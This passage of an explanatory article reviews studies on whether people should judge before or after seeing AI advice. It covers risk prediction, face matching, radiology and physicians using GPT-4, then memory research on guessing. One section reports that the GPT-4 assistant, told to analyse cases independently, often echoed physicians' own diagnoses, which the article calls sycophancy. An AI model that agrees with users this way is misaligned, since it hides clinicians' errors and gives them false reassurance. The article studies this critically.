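In a second experiment, the students who knew the food did not have to give a first estimate, but they still did worse by about the same amount. Knowing what they were judging seems to have been enough to bias them towards some of the advice. By the same logic, a radiologist who sees AI advice first may still form and favour a private opinion.

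In a third experiment, students learned the name of the food only after they had made an estimate from the advice. Their final answers were off by an average of 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who knew the food from the start. This favours seeing advice first, but the students had five opinions to combine, and a simple average of those opinions was more accurate than either group's answers. A radiologist usually has only one AI's opinion and can't put off looking at the image.

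Judging first can also affect the advisor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they ask for advice, which can make the advice less independent. A person who types their own diagnosis into a chatbot might influence its answer, but the radiologists at Mars could not influence the AI because it had already made its estimates.

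### When is the trade worthwhile?

The benefit of judging first depends on how often each side is right when the other is wrong. With two options, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", there are four kinds of case. Here "person" means the judgment someone would make without the AI:

| Who is right? | Share of cases | When is the final decision right? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *b* | Always, if the person keeps the shared answer |
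| Only the person | *q* | When the person rejects the advice, at rate *r* |
| Only the AI | *s* | When the person accepts the advice, at rate *a* |
| Neither | The rest | Never, if the person keeps the shared answer |

Assuming that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it, the share of correct final decisions is:

accuracy = *b* + *q* · *r* + *s* · *a*

Overreliance lowers *r* and underreliance lowers *a*. If judging first makes people more sceptical, it will tend to raise *r* and lower *a*. It improves accuracy overall if

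(gain in *r*) × *q* > (loss in *a*) × *s*

If judging first only makes people more stubborn, so that *r* rises by exactly as much as *a* falls, it helps only when *q* is larger than *s*. That means the person must be more accurate than the AI, since the person's accuracy is *b* + *q* and the AI's is *b* + *s*. When the AI is more accurate, judging first helps only if it improves people's ability to tell good advice from bad, so that *r* rises by more than *a* falls.

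An example with invented numbers shows how judging first can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs. When they see the advice first, they accept 80% of the right advice that contradicts their own judgment (*a* = 0.8) and reject 40% of the wrong advice (*r* = 0.4). When they judge first, *a* falls to 0.6 and *r* rises to 0.7.

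| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (*b*) | 59.5% | 42% |
| Only the person right (*q*) | 10.5% | 28% |
| Only the AI right (*s*) | 25.5% | 18% |
| **Accuracy with advice-first** | 84.1% | 67.6% |
| **Accuracy with judge-first** | 82.2% | 72.4% |

With the better AI, judging first yields 59.5 + (10.5 × 0.7) + (25.5 × 0.6), or about 82.2, correct decisions per hundred. It prevents about three errors per hundred that bad advice would have caused, but adds about five because people reject good advice. With the weaker AI, it prevents more than eight errors and adds fewer than four. The two procedures are equally accurate when the AI is right about 78% of the time.

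Neither procedure makes good use of the better AI, since the person could reach 85% by accepting all its advice. With the weaker AI, advice-first is worse than having no AI, because the person is right 70% of the time alone, while judge-first does better than either the person or the AI alone.

People and AI often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If their individual accuracy stays the same, more shared mistakes mean fewer disagreements, so the choice of procedure matters less. If the share of cases that both get right rose by five percentage points, the break-even point in this example would fall only from 78% to 76%.

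Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that people alone get right 60 to 70% of the time, and the AI in their experiment was right 70% of the time. If the invented rates applied to their experiment and errors were independent, a person who was right 70% of the time alone would reach 76.3% accuracy by judging first and 74.2% by seeing the advice first. For a person who was right 60% of the time alone, the two orders would be about equally accurate. Small differences in skill can therefore determine which order is better, even if people respond to advice in the same way.

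The formula leaves out any improvement in the first judgment. People who have to commit to an answer may examine the evidence more carefully than people who have already seen the AI's answer. With the 85% accurate AI, judge-first would overtake advice-first if this extra effort raised the accuracy of the first judgment from 70% to just over 74%. But people who know that advice is coming may give a careless first answer. If the accuracy of that answer fell to 65%, the final accuracy of judge-first would drop to 79.9%.

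## Does judging first improve decisions in laboratory experiments?

In most laboratory experiments, people who judge first do about as well as people who see the AI's advice from the start, or slightly better. The gains seem to come mainly from better use of good advice. There is only weak evidence that judging first protects against bad advice, which is the reason designers more often give for recommending it, because many people who start with the right answer give it up when an AI disagrees.

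### A small gain in predicting risk

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) contains an early, often-cited result in favour of judging first. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 1,156 people read profiles of criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In a second task, 732 people estimated the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. The cases were real, so Green and Chen knew how each had turned out.

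Each person made 40 estimates, in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned more for accurate ones. The score for an estimate is 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who estimates a 70% risk for a defendant who misses court has an error of 0.3 and scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.75 on each estimate.

Green and Chen assigned people at random to six conditions. These are the average scores for the three that matter here, along with the algorithm's own:

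| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judge-first, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judge-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging first produced the best human scores in both tasks. Its advantage over seeing the algorithm's estimate immediately was statistically significant but very small (*d* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.05). Even at *d* = 0.05, the average judge-first estimate was better than only about 52% of the estimates from people who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately. People would have done better by copying the algorithm every time.

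More surprisingly, the judge-first group's first estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for the case, scored almost as well as those of people who had seen it. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases had trained the judge-first group.

They may have learned only that most risks are fairly low, and seeing a few of the algorithm's estimates might have been enough for that. About 32% of the defendants and 26% of the borrowers had the bad outcome, so someone who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 on defendants and 0.81 on loans. People who saw the estimates at once could also have learned that most risks are low, so this doesn't explain the small advantage that judge-first kept at the end.

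Judging first did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The algorithm's influence on their estimate in a given case was not reliably related to its accuracy in that case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the data on defendants and found that the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, the person's estimate became less accurate after they saw the algorithm's.

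People's confidence in their first answer is a poor guide to when they should resist an AI's advice. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58). In Green and Chen's judge-first groups, however, confidence had no reliable relation to accuracy when people judged defendants, and more confident people did slightly worse when judging loans.

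Judging first did have one advantage, a smaller racial disparity, which the accuracy scores don't measure. When people saw the algorithm's estimate at once, their adjustments raised the estimated risk for Black defendants relative to white defendants by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when people judged first.

Other evidence on this kind of task also suggests a small benefit at most. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an online experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict re-arrest. Final performance was similar whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's advice. However, those who judged first came closer to what an ideally rational person could have achieved with the same information, a more favourable interpretation of judging first than Fogliato and colleagues' own.

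### When the advice is wrong

An average over many cases can hide what happens when the AI makes a mistake. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated AI whose mistakes the researchers controlled. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. The AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

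Half the participants first rated the probability of guilt (low, medium or high) without help, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their own. The other half took these steps in the opposite order, so everyone answered twice, once with the AI's rating on the screen and once without it.

In the third case, 66% of the judge-first group gave the right answer before they saw the AI's wrong rating. In the other group, only 37% were right when they gave their own judgment after seeing it. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show that judging first prevents the harm, since the judge-first group hadn't seen the advice yet. Once they had, only 43% were right. The corresponding figure for the group that saw the AI's rating first was 34%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

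Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the AI's wrong rating, as did 15 of the 76 who didn't. Far more chose "medium" (32 and 35 people, respectively), which was also wrong. Some would have chosen it anyway, but wrong advice can evidently lead people away from the right answer without persuading them to accept the AI's, and a study that counted only overreliance would miss this effect.

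The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a wrong AI rating in three of them. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements, so the right answer should have been obvious. People gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty). In the cases where the AI was wrong, these were the averages:

| Witnesses pointed to | Had not seen the AI's rating | Had seen the AI's rating |
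|---|---|---|
| Innocence | 18 | 28 |
| Guilt | 80 | 71 |

A wrong AI rating moved people's judgments by about ten points, even in easy cases. But with the rating on the screen, the two orders again led to nearly the same result. In the judge-first group, 31% got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% in the other group.

Correct advice helped less consistently. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's ratings got both the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who had not. In the second, correct advice moved judgments only two to four points closer to the witnesses, perhaps because the evidence was clear enough without it.

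Judging first may even make wrong advice more persuasive. Nguyen and Do (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave Vietnamese economics students a multiple-choice question about a passage on Hollywood. An AI had written a confident argument for one of the wrong options. One group of 49 students read the argument before answering. A second group of 42 answered first, then read the argument and answered again. A third group of 30 did the same, but also read some AI guidance on the passage before their first answer.

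| | Chose the right answer | Chose the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Argument shown at once** | 45% | 35% |
| **Judge-first** | | |
| Before the argument | 36% | 40% |
| After the argument | 21% | 64% |
| **Judge-first with guidance** | | |
| Before the argument | 47% | 23% |
| After the argument | 20% | 53% |

At least 14 of the 29 students in the judge-first groups who started with the right answer must have abandoned it. Their confidence in their answers did not change reliably, so some may have switched without being convinced.

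The comparison with the group that saw the argument at once is less trustworthy. Nguyen and Do used a single question, and students joined a group by picking the top option in a shuffled list, which is a weak way to randomize. Students who saw the wrong argument at once also did better than the second group had before seeing any AI answer. Wrong advice can't have caused that, so the groups may have differed from the start.

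The drop within the judge-first groups is easier to believe, because it compares the same students before and after they saw the AI's advice. The AI's text gave reasons for choosing a wrong option and rejecting the right one. Students who had just chosen the right option may have read this as a teacher's correction, which they usually have good reason to accept.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

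Showing advice only when it contradicts the person's first answer is one way to save time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) with 86 people, who judged whether each of 120 pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

Everyone did 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's answer shown immediately, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When the answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 43.58% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.17%, which was better than without help but not significantly different from when they saw the AI's answer immediately.

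Kokje and colleagues sorted the errors into types, as percentages of all the pairs in each condition:

| | AI's answer shown at once | Judge-first, shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Does not apply | 1.92% |
| **All errors** | 7.70% | 6.83% |

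The weakness of this design is the case in the third row, where the person and the AI both mistake two men for one and nothing on the screen suggests a problem. Showing the AI's answer wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed the mistake. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake without having seen its answer.

These shared mistakes also make the drop in overreliance, from 2.12% to 0.90%, look better than it is. The 2.12% for seeing the AI's answer immediately includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, but the 0.90% for judging first leaves them out and lists them in a separate row. Adding that row back gives 2.82%, so people ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often when they judged first than when they saw it immediately.

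The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also increase underreliance. Its own counts for this experiment show less underreliance, since people who judged first rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. The conclusion seems to rest partly on how often people agreed with advice they saw. People who judged first saw advice only after they had already disagreed with it, so they would be expected to agree with it less often even if they were no more sceptical.

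The same figures can go into the formula for the accuracy of final decisions. On about 5.6% of pairs, only the person was right at first, and people kept that answer 84% of the time. On 9.8%, only the AI was right, and people accepted its answer 59% of the time. Because people distinguished between good and bad advice, their final decisions were slightly more accurate than both their own first answers (88.3%) and the AI's answers. But the lead over the AI is tiny, and in each condition each person saw only three pairs on which the AI was wrong.

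Kokje and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people could ask for help but did not have to answer first, so neither tests judging first. In one, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer and did so for 27% of the face pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the answer, but they relied on the AI too little when it was right and did slightly worse on those pairs, often because they hadn't asked. In the other, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were, but this did not improve their accuracy.

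Noti and Chen tested a more ambitious way of deciding when to show advice. They returned to the task of predicting what defendants would do, with 1,096 new participants, all of whom made a first estimate. For one group, software trained on other people's estimates predicted whether the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant, and showed the algorithm's estimate only if so. Participants in this group saw the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases.

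This group scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own and 0.719 for people who never saw it. They accepted 74% of the advice they received, while those who always received it accepted 31%. When the software chose cases at random, people still accepted 68% of the advice but scored only 0.755. Advice seems to become more persuasive when it is rare, which helps only if the software picks the right moments. Since everyone made a first estimate, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

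### When the advice is right

The largest advantage for judging first comes from an experiment in which the AI never made a mistake. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles famous for misleading intuition. One was the bat-and-ball problem. In its usual form, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The other was the Monty Hall problem, about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors.

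Each puzzle had five possible answers. One group worked without help. A second group could click on up to three ready-made prompts and read ChatGPT's replies. A third group first saw the puzzle without the prompts, then saw it again with them. Participants in this group could skip the first answer, though almost nobody did.

| | People | Correct answers | Prompts opened per person |
|---|---|---|---|
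| No help | 50 | 33% | None available |
| ChatGPT available at once | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Judge-first, before ChatGPT | 39 | 38% | None available |
| Judge-first, after ChatGPT | 39 | 67% | 1.33 |

People who judged first did 18 percentage points better than people who had ChatGPT from the start, and they opened about twice as many prompts. At least 15 of the 41 people with immediate access can't have opened any. Much of the advantage may therefore come from people looking at an answer they would otherwise have ignored.

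Hussein Keke and colleagues explain the result by saying that people who have committed to an answer notice when ChatGPT's is different, and that this makes them think harder. That may explain what people did after reading a reply, but not why they opened the first prompt, because they didn't yet know that ChatGPT disagreed. Perhaps being asked the same question twice made them doubt their answer, or the prompts stood out more because they were the only new thing on the screen.

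The size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers used only two puzzles and excluded 17 people whose reports of using ChatGPT did not match what they had done. Judging first affects whether people use ChatGPT, so excluding people on this basis could have made the groups less comparable.

Since ChatGPT was always right, the experiment shows only that judging first can help people use good advice. A procedure that leads people to consult an AI more often could do harm if the AI were wrong.

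### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears when the comparison is the same. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in four of them:

| | Was the AI right? | Judge-first, before advice | Judge-first, after advice | Advice at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, third case | No | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| Nguyen and Do, without guidance | No | 36% | 21% | 45% |
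| Kokje and colleagues | 92.5% of the time | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Hussein Keke and colleagues | Always | 38% | 67% | 49% |

How people's performance changes after they see advice depends mostly on the quality of the advice. They do better when the AI is usually right and worse when it is wrong. The effect of judging first is the difference between the last two columns, and it is often much smaller than the change after advice. In the face-matching experiment, for example, people improved by about five points after seeing the AI's answers, but judging first added less than one point.

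The table gives little sign that judging first helps most when the AI is wrong, as we would expect if it mainly made people more sceptical. The only large advantage comes from the experiment where the AI was always right. In the two results with wrong advice, judging first improved decisions in one and worsened them in the other.

These experiments also used very different tasks, so the accuracy of the AI may not explain why their results differ. The face-matching experiment is useful here because the same people did the same task with both right and wrong advice. Judging first led to fewer errors than seeing the AI's answer immediately when the AI was right, and more when it was wrong. But people in that experiment never saw advice that agreed with them, so an ordinary judge-first procedure might have different effects.

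The task probably matters too. The puzzles have a tempting wrong answer that can stop people from looking for help, so a procedure that sends them to a reliable source can help a lot. With the faces, people were already right 88% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Even a good algorithm's estimates of a defendant's risk are uncertain, and a person whose own estimate differs can't easily tell which is closer.

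Judging first made no reliable difference even in the criminal cases, where bad advice should have been easiest to resist because the witness statements were enough to show that the AI was wrong. But nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople with little experience of the task. Specialists usually have better reasons for their first answers, which could help them defend a right answer but also make it harder for them to give up a wrong one.

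## Does judging first help clinicians?

In the studies so far, clinicians who judged first made no better decisions than those who saw the AI's advice from the start, and in some studies they made worse ones. Judging first made them less influenced by the AI, but the AI was usually about as accurate as they were or more accurate, so they also followed less of its good advice. Language models add another difficulty, because a model that sees the clinician's answer may no longer give an independent one.

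### Sticking with the first diagnosis

The eight veterinary radiologists at Mars who judged before seeing the AI's estimates rarely changed their answers afterward. Together they marked 10,560 findings as present or absent, and they changed 70 after seeing the estimates. Even when their first answer contradicted the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time, whereas the laypeople who matched faces for Kokje and colleagues switched in 44% of disagreements.

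The other 11 radiologists saw the AI's estimates from the start. Fogliato and colleagues report that these radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. The gap looks small partly because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one image. Among findings that the AI flagged with a red triangle, the radiologists who saw the estimates from the start marked 71% as present, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

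The triangle itself seems to have influenced the radiologists' decisions. It appeared at a rating of 60% but not at 59%, although the two ratings hardly differ. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing this threshold made advice-first radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to mark a finding as present, and judge-first radiologists 11 points more likely. The judge-first radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared, so something else must explain most of their 11-point increase. The 13-point difference between the groups is probably a better estimate of the triangle's effect.

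This anchoring mainly affected findings that were not critical for the animal. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists who saw its advice first marked the finding as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists checked closely for critical findings regardless of the AI's advice.

### Which order leads to better diagnoses?

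Agreeing more with the AI made little difference to the Mars radiologists' accuracy, which was 91% with advice-first and 90% with judge-first. The AI alone reached 94%. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. The advice-first group was also only slightly better on other measures. It missed 16% of the findings that were present, compared with 17% for the judge-first group, and 42% of the findings it marked as present were correct, compared with 39%. The study was too small to detect differences of this size.

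Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences.

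The 27 physicians in the advice-first group could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers. The physicians who marked the answers did not know where each one came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge-first, before the AI | 75% |
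| Judge-first, after the AI | 82% |
| Advice-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did with ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Even so, a large benefit from judging first is unlikely in this setting, because the 95% interval runs from 7.6 points in favour of advice-first to 1.7 points in favour of judge-first.

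The advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a physician would act on. This is the trial's strongest evidence against judging first, but it was one of several secondary comparisons. It also came from a simple t-test, which, unlike the main analysis, did not account for the same physician answering several cases.

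Besides the order, the two groups differed in how they saw the AI's comparison of the two analyses. The AI showed it to the judge-first group automatically, while the advice-first group could choose whether to see it. A written case also includes information that a physician in a clinic would have to gather by deciding what to ask, examine and test. An AI may do better with an organized summary than with a real patient.

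In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues found a clearer advantage for seeing the advice first in two studies, although they had expected the opposite. In one, they randomly split 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena between the two orders. Each doctor read 20 ECGs (electrical recordings of the heart) with a simulated AI that was right on about 70% of them. In the other, 12 Italian radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each order, with a simulated AI that was right on 80%. For half the scans in each order, the radiologists also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's answer.

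| | Without AI | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECGs** | | | |
| Novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |
| **Knee scans without heatmaps** | | | |
| Less expert radiologists | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| More expert radiologists | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| **Knee scans with heatmaps** | | | |
| Less expert radiologists | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| More expert radiologists | 81% | 80% | 86% |

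For the knee scans, the advantage of seeing the advice first comes entirely from the cases with heatmaps. Judging first was as good or slightly better when there were no heatmaps, but with heatmaps, radiologists who judged first did no better than they had without any AI. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, but that doesn't explain why heatmaps seemed to do harm only when radiologists judged first. With 12 radiologists, the differences between individual conditions were not statistically significant, so the pattern may not replicate.

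The gap for the ECGs is much larger, at 14 to 20 points. The advice-first novices reached 83% with an AI that was right 70% of the time, so they must have corrected at least 13 of every 30 AI mistakes, even though novices working alone got fewer than half the ECGs right. The judge-first experts gained only two points from the same AI. Stubbornness might explain some of this. But the advice-first group never gave an unaided diagnosis, so we can't directly check whether the two groups were equally good to begin with.

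### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Judging first could give some protection against the AI's mistakes that average scores don't show, and even specialists need that protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

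One reason may be that people look less carefully when an AI has flagged nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Their eyes also rested on these images less often and for less time. This is a good reason to examine the image before seeing the AI's answer, although neither experiment compared the two orders.

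At Mars, judging first may have given some protection. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the right answer is most certain:

| | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94% | 96% |
| AI wrong | 66% | 62% |

The radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong, which was rare. If the AI was right on 94% of these findings, as it was overall, judging first would prevent about two errors per thousand findings and add about 19. The differences are too uncertain to take these numbers literally, but the pattern matches the earlier invented example with the more accurate AI.

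Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested wrong advice more directly at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers had moved the AI's rating by one category without telling the radiologists.

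When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference of four cases could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also has the same flaw as the one in the face-matching experiment. The judge-first rate leaves out radiologists who had already made the AI's mistake alone, while the advice-first rate can include them. Adding those cases could erase or reverse the small difference. AuntMinnieEurope does not say how the researchers assigned mammograms to the two orders, so one set may have been harder than the other.

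Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. This is hard to reconcile with the knee scans, where heatmaps seemed to make the judge-first approach worse. In Milan, the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice, and that familiarity may have helped. Or the heatmaps may still have reflected the AI's original rating, so that they sometimes clashed with the altered one and revealed the mistake.

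Half the mammograms in this study showed cancer, and the AI made far more errors than a hospital would accept. The rates therefore show that radiologists can be misled whether or not they judge first, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Time and confidence

Requiring a first judgment did not slow clinicians down much. At Mars, the average time per image was 191 seconds with judge-first and 189 with advice-first, although radiologists varied so widely that a real difference could have gone undetected. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the advice first, but the difference was not significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

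To measure confidence, Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists whether they would want a colleague's opinion on each finding. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the advice first wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The two groups gave similar estimates of how likely the findings were.

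This complicates the argument that judging first helps people notice when they disagree with the AI. Radiologists who judged first could see the disagreement but seem to have treated it as less of a warning. They often spent little time on the AI's estimates and called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes extra effort, so people are more inclined to disregard advice that arrives afterwards. The evidence on second opinions is limited because some radiologists never asked for one.

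### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

Unlike the AI at Mars, a language model can use whatever the clinician types. In the judge-first group of Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI had explicit instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers.

These instructions often failed. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the AI had received the physician's answers. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, the researchers compared the judge-first physicians' answers with lists the AI had produced for the advice-first group before it had received anyone's diagnoses. Only 3% of those lists contained all three. For next steps, the figures were 52% and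 24%.

The researchers chose this analysis after noticing the problem in the transcripts, and the sample covered only two of the six cases. Even so, the difference in diagnoses, about 14 cases against one, is unlikely to be chance. It also fits the known tendency of language models to agree with their users, called sycophancy, which Everett and colleagues link to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

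An AI that copies the clinician's answer makes their agreement less informative. Suppose again that a clinician is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, that an AI is right 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time. If the AI copied the clinician's answer in half of all cases, they would agree more often, which would reassure a clinician who didn't know about the copying, but they would be right in only 79% of the cases where they agreed. The AI would also point out only half as many of the clinician's mistakes.

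The trial does not show how much harm this did. The AI gave five diagnoses for each case, so it could include all three of the physician's and still add two of its own. After the judge-first physicians saw its analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But if the AI repeated some of their mistakes, that may partly explain why they finished behind the advice-first group.

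Judging first keeps the clinician's answer independent of the AI's, but the AI's answer is independent only if it is produced without access to the clinician's. Telling a language model to ignore an answer it has already received is evidently not enough. It is safer to send the model only the case and hide its analysis until the clinician has answered. The AI can then compare the two.

### Should clinicians always read first?

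These studies do not support a general rule that clinicians must read first to make their diagnoses more accurate. None found that reading first had a clear overall benefit, and the significant differences in accuracy favoured seeing the advice immediately. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer procedure may require a first reading without AI, but their results give this little support, because radiologists who had first read the mammogram correctly often gave up their answer after seeing the AI's advice.

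The evidence against such a rule is not strong either. The studies were small, and they used simulated advice, written cases or single X-ray images without the patient's history. None tracked patient outcomes. Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while a missed cancer may do much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. A hospital could reasonably accept a few more of the less serious errors to prevent more serious ones, but it would need evidence that judging first does prevent them. At Mars, the two groups missed critical findings at nearly the same rate (15% with judge-first and 14% with advice-first).

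A rule that clinicians judge first would make more sense for an AI that is less accurate than they are, or one that nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients. The rule would also need to ensure that clinicians consider the AI's advice afterwards. The Mars radiologists changed fewer than 1% of their first answers, so a clinic using the same procedure might pay for an AI and get nearly the same diagnoses as before.

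Cabitza and colleagues still recommend having clinicians judge first when a hospital introduces an AI, and for short periods at regular intervals after that. Their aim is more to keep a record of unaided judgments than to make each diagnosis accurate. The hospital can use that record to check whether its clinicians are losing skill and whether the AI adds anything to what they would have decided alone.

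## Do people dislike the methods that help them?

Learners often underrate the methods that help them, especially when they keep getting answers wrong and can't see that their memory is improving. The evidence that the same is true of AI advice is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the best-known experiment, people considered the designs that made them think to be more complex, but they did not clearly trust or like them less.

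### What learners believe about guessing

In Huelser and Metcalfe's *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, participants took a memory test and then ranked guessing and reading by how well each had worked. Pan and Rivers (2023) report in *Metacognitive awareness of the pretesting effect improves with self-regulation support* that these participants consistently ranked guessing lower, although it had just helped them remember more of the related pairs.

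People make the same mistake about single word pairs. *Guessing can benefit memory for related word pairs* (Zawadzka, Zaborowska and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people thought they were less likely to remember a pair if they had guessed at it first.

Pan and Rivers tested whether experience corrects this belief. In their first experiment, 47 people learned 32 word pairs, half by guessing and half by reading. They predicted how many of each they would recall, took a test five minutes later, then repeated the procedure with new pairs. Guessing improved their memory both times, but their predictions did not favour it in either round, even among the 70% who had done better with guessing in the first.

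People may overlook the benefit of guessing partly because they can't easily track their scores for each method when a test mixes guessing and reading. In later experiments, Pan and Rivers showed people their scores for both methods, sometimes next to the scores they had predicted. Across five experiments, people needed this kind of help before they recognized that guessing worked better.

Most students also start out wanting to avoid mistakes, though they seem to value being corrected. *The benefits of impossible tests* cites a survey of North American undergraduates in which 91% said avoiding errors while studying was moderately or very important. When they had practice questions, 74% tried them after studying the topic and only 14% tried them before. Yet 96% said that studying feedback after an error was helpful.

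An experiment with a higher success rate had a different result. Chua and Pan (2026), in *Duolingo-inspired pretesting with words and pictures improves vocabulary learning*, taught people Spanish nouns with exercises like those in language apps. In the first of four experiments, 58 people either saw a word with its picture or first guessed which of four pictures matched the word. Afterwards, 62% said guessing had helped them more and 31% said reading had. In another experiment, where people had to pick the Spanish word for a picture, 45% favored guessing and 43% favored reading.

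These learners guessed correctly 35 to 38% of the time, compared with about 3% in Pan and Rivers's first experiment. Chua and Pan suggest that this higher success rate may be one reason for the difference, because earlier studies found that people enjoy tests when they can answer some of the questions. Learners may mind failure more than effort, but the pictures and multiple-choice format could also have made guessing more pleasant.

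### Feeling that you have learned

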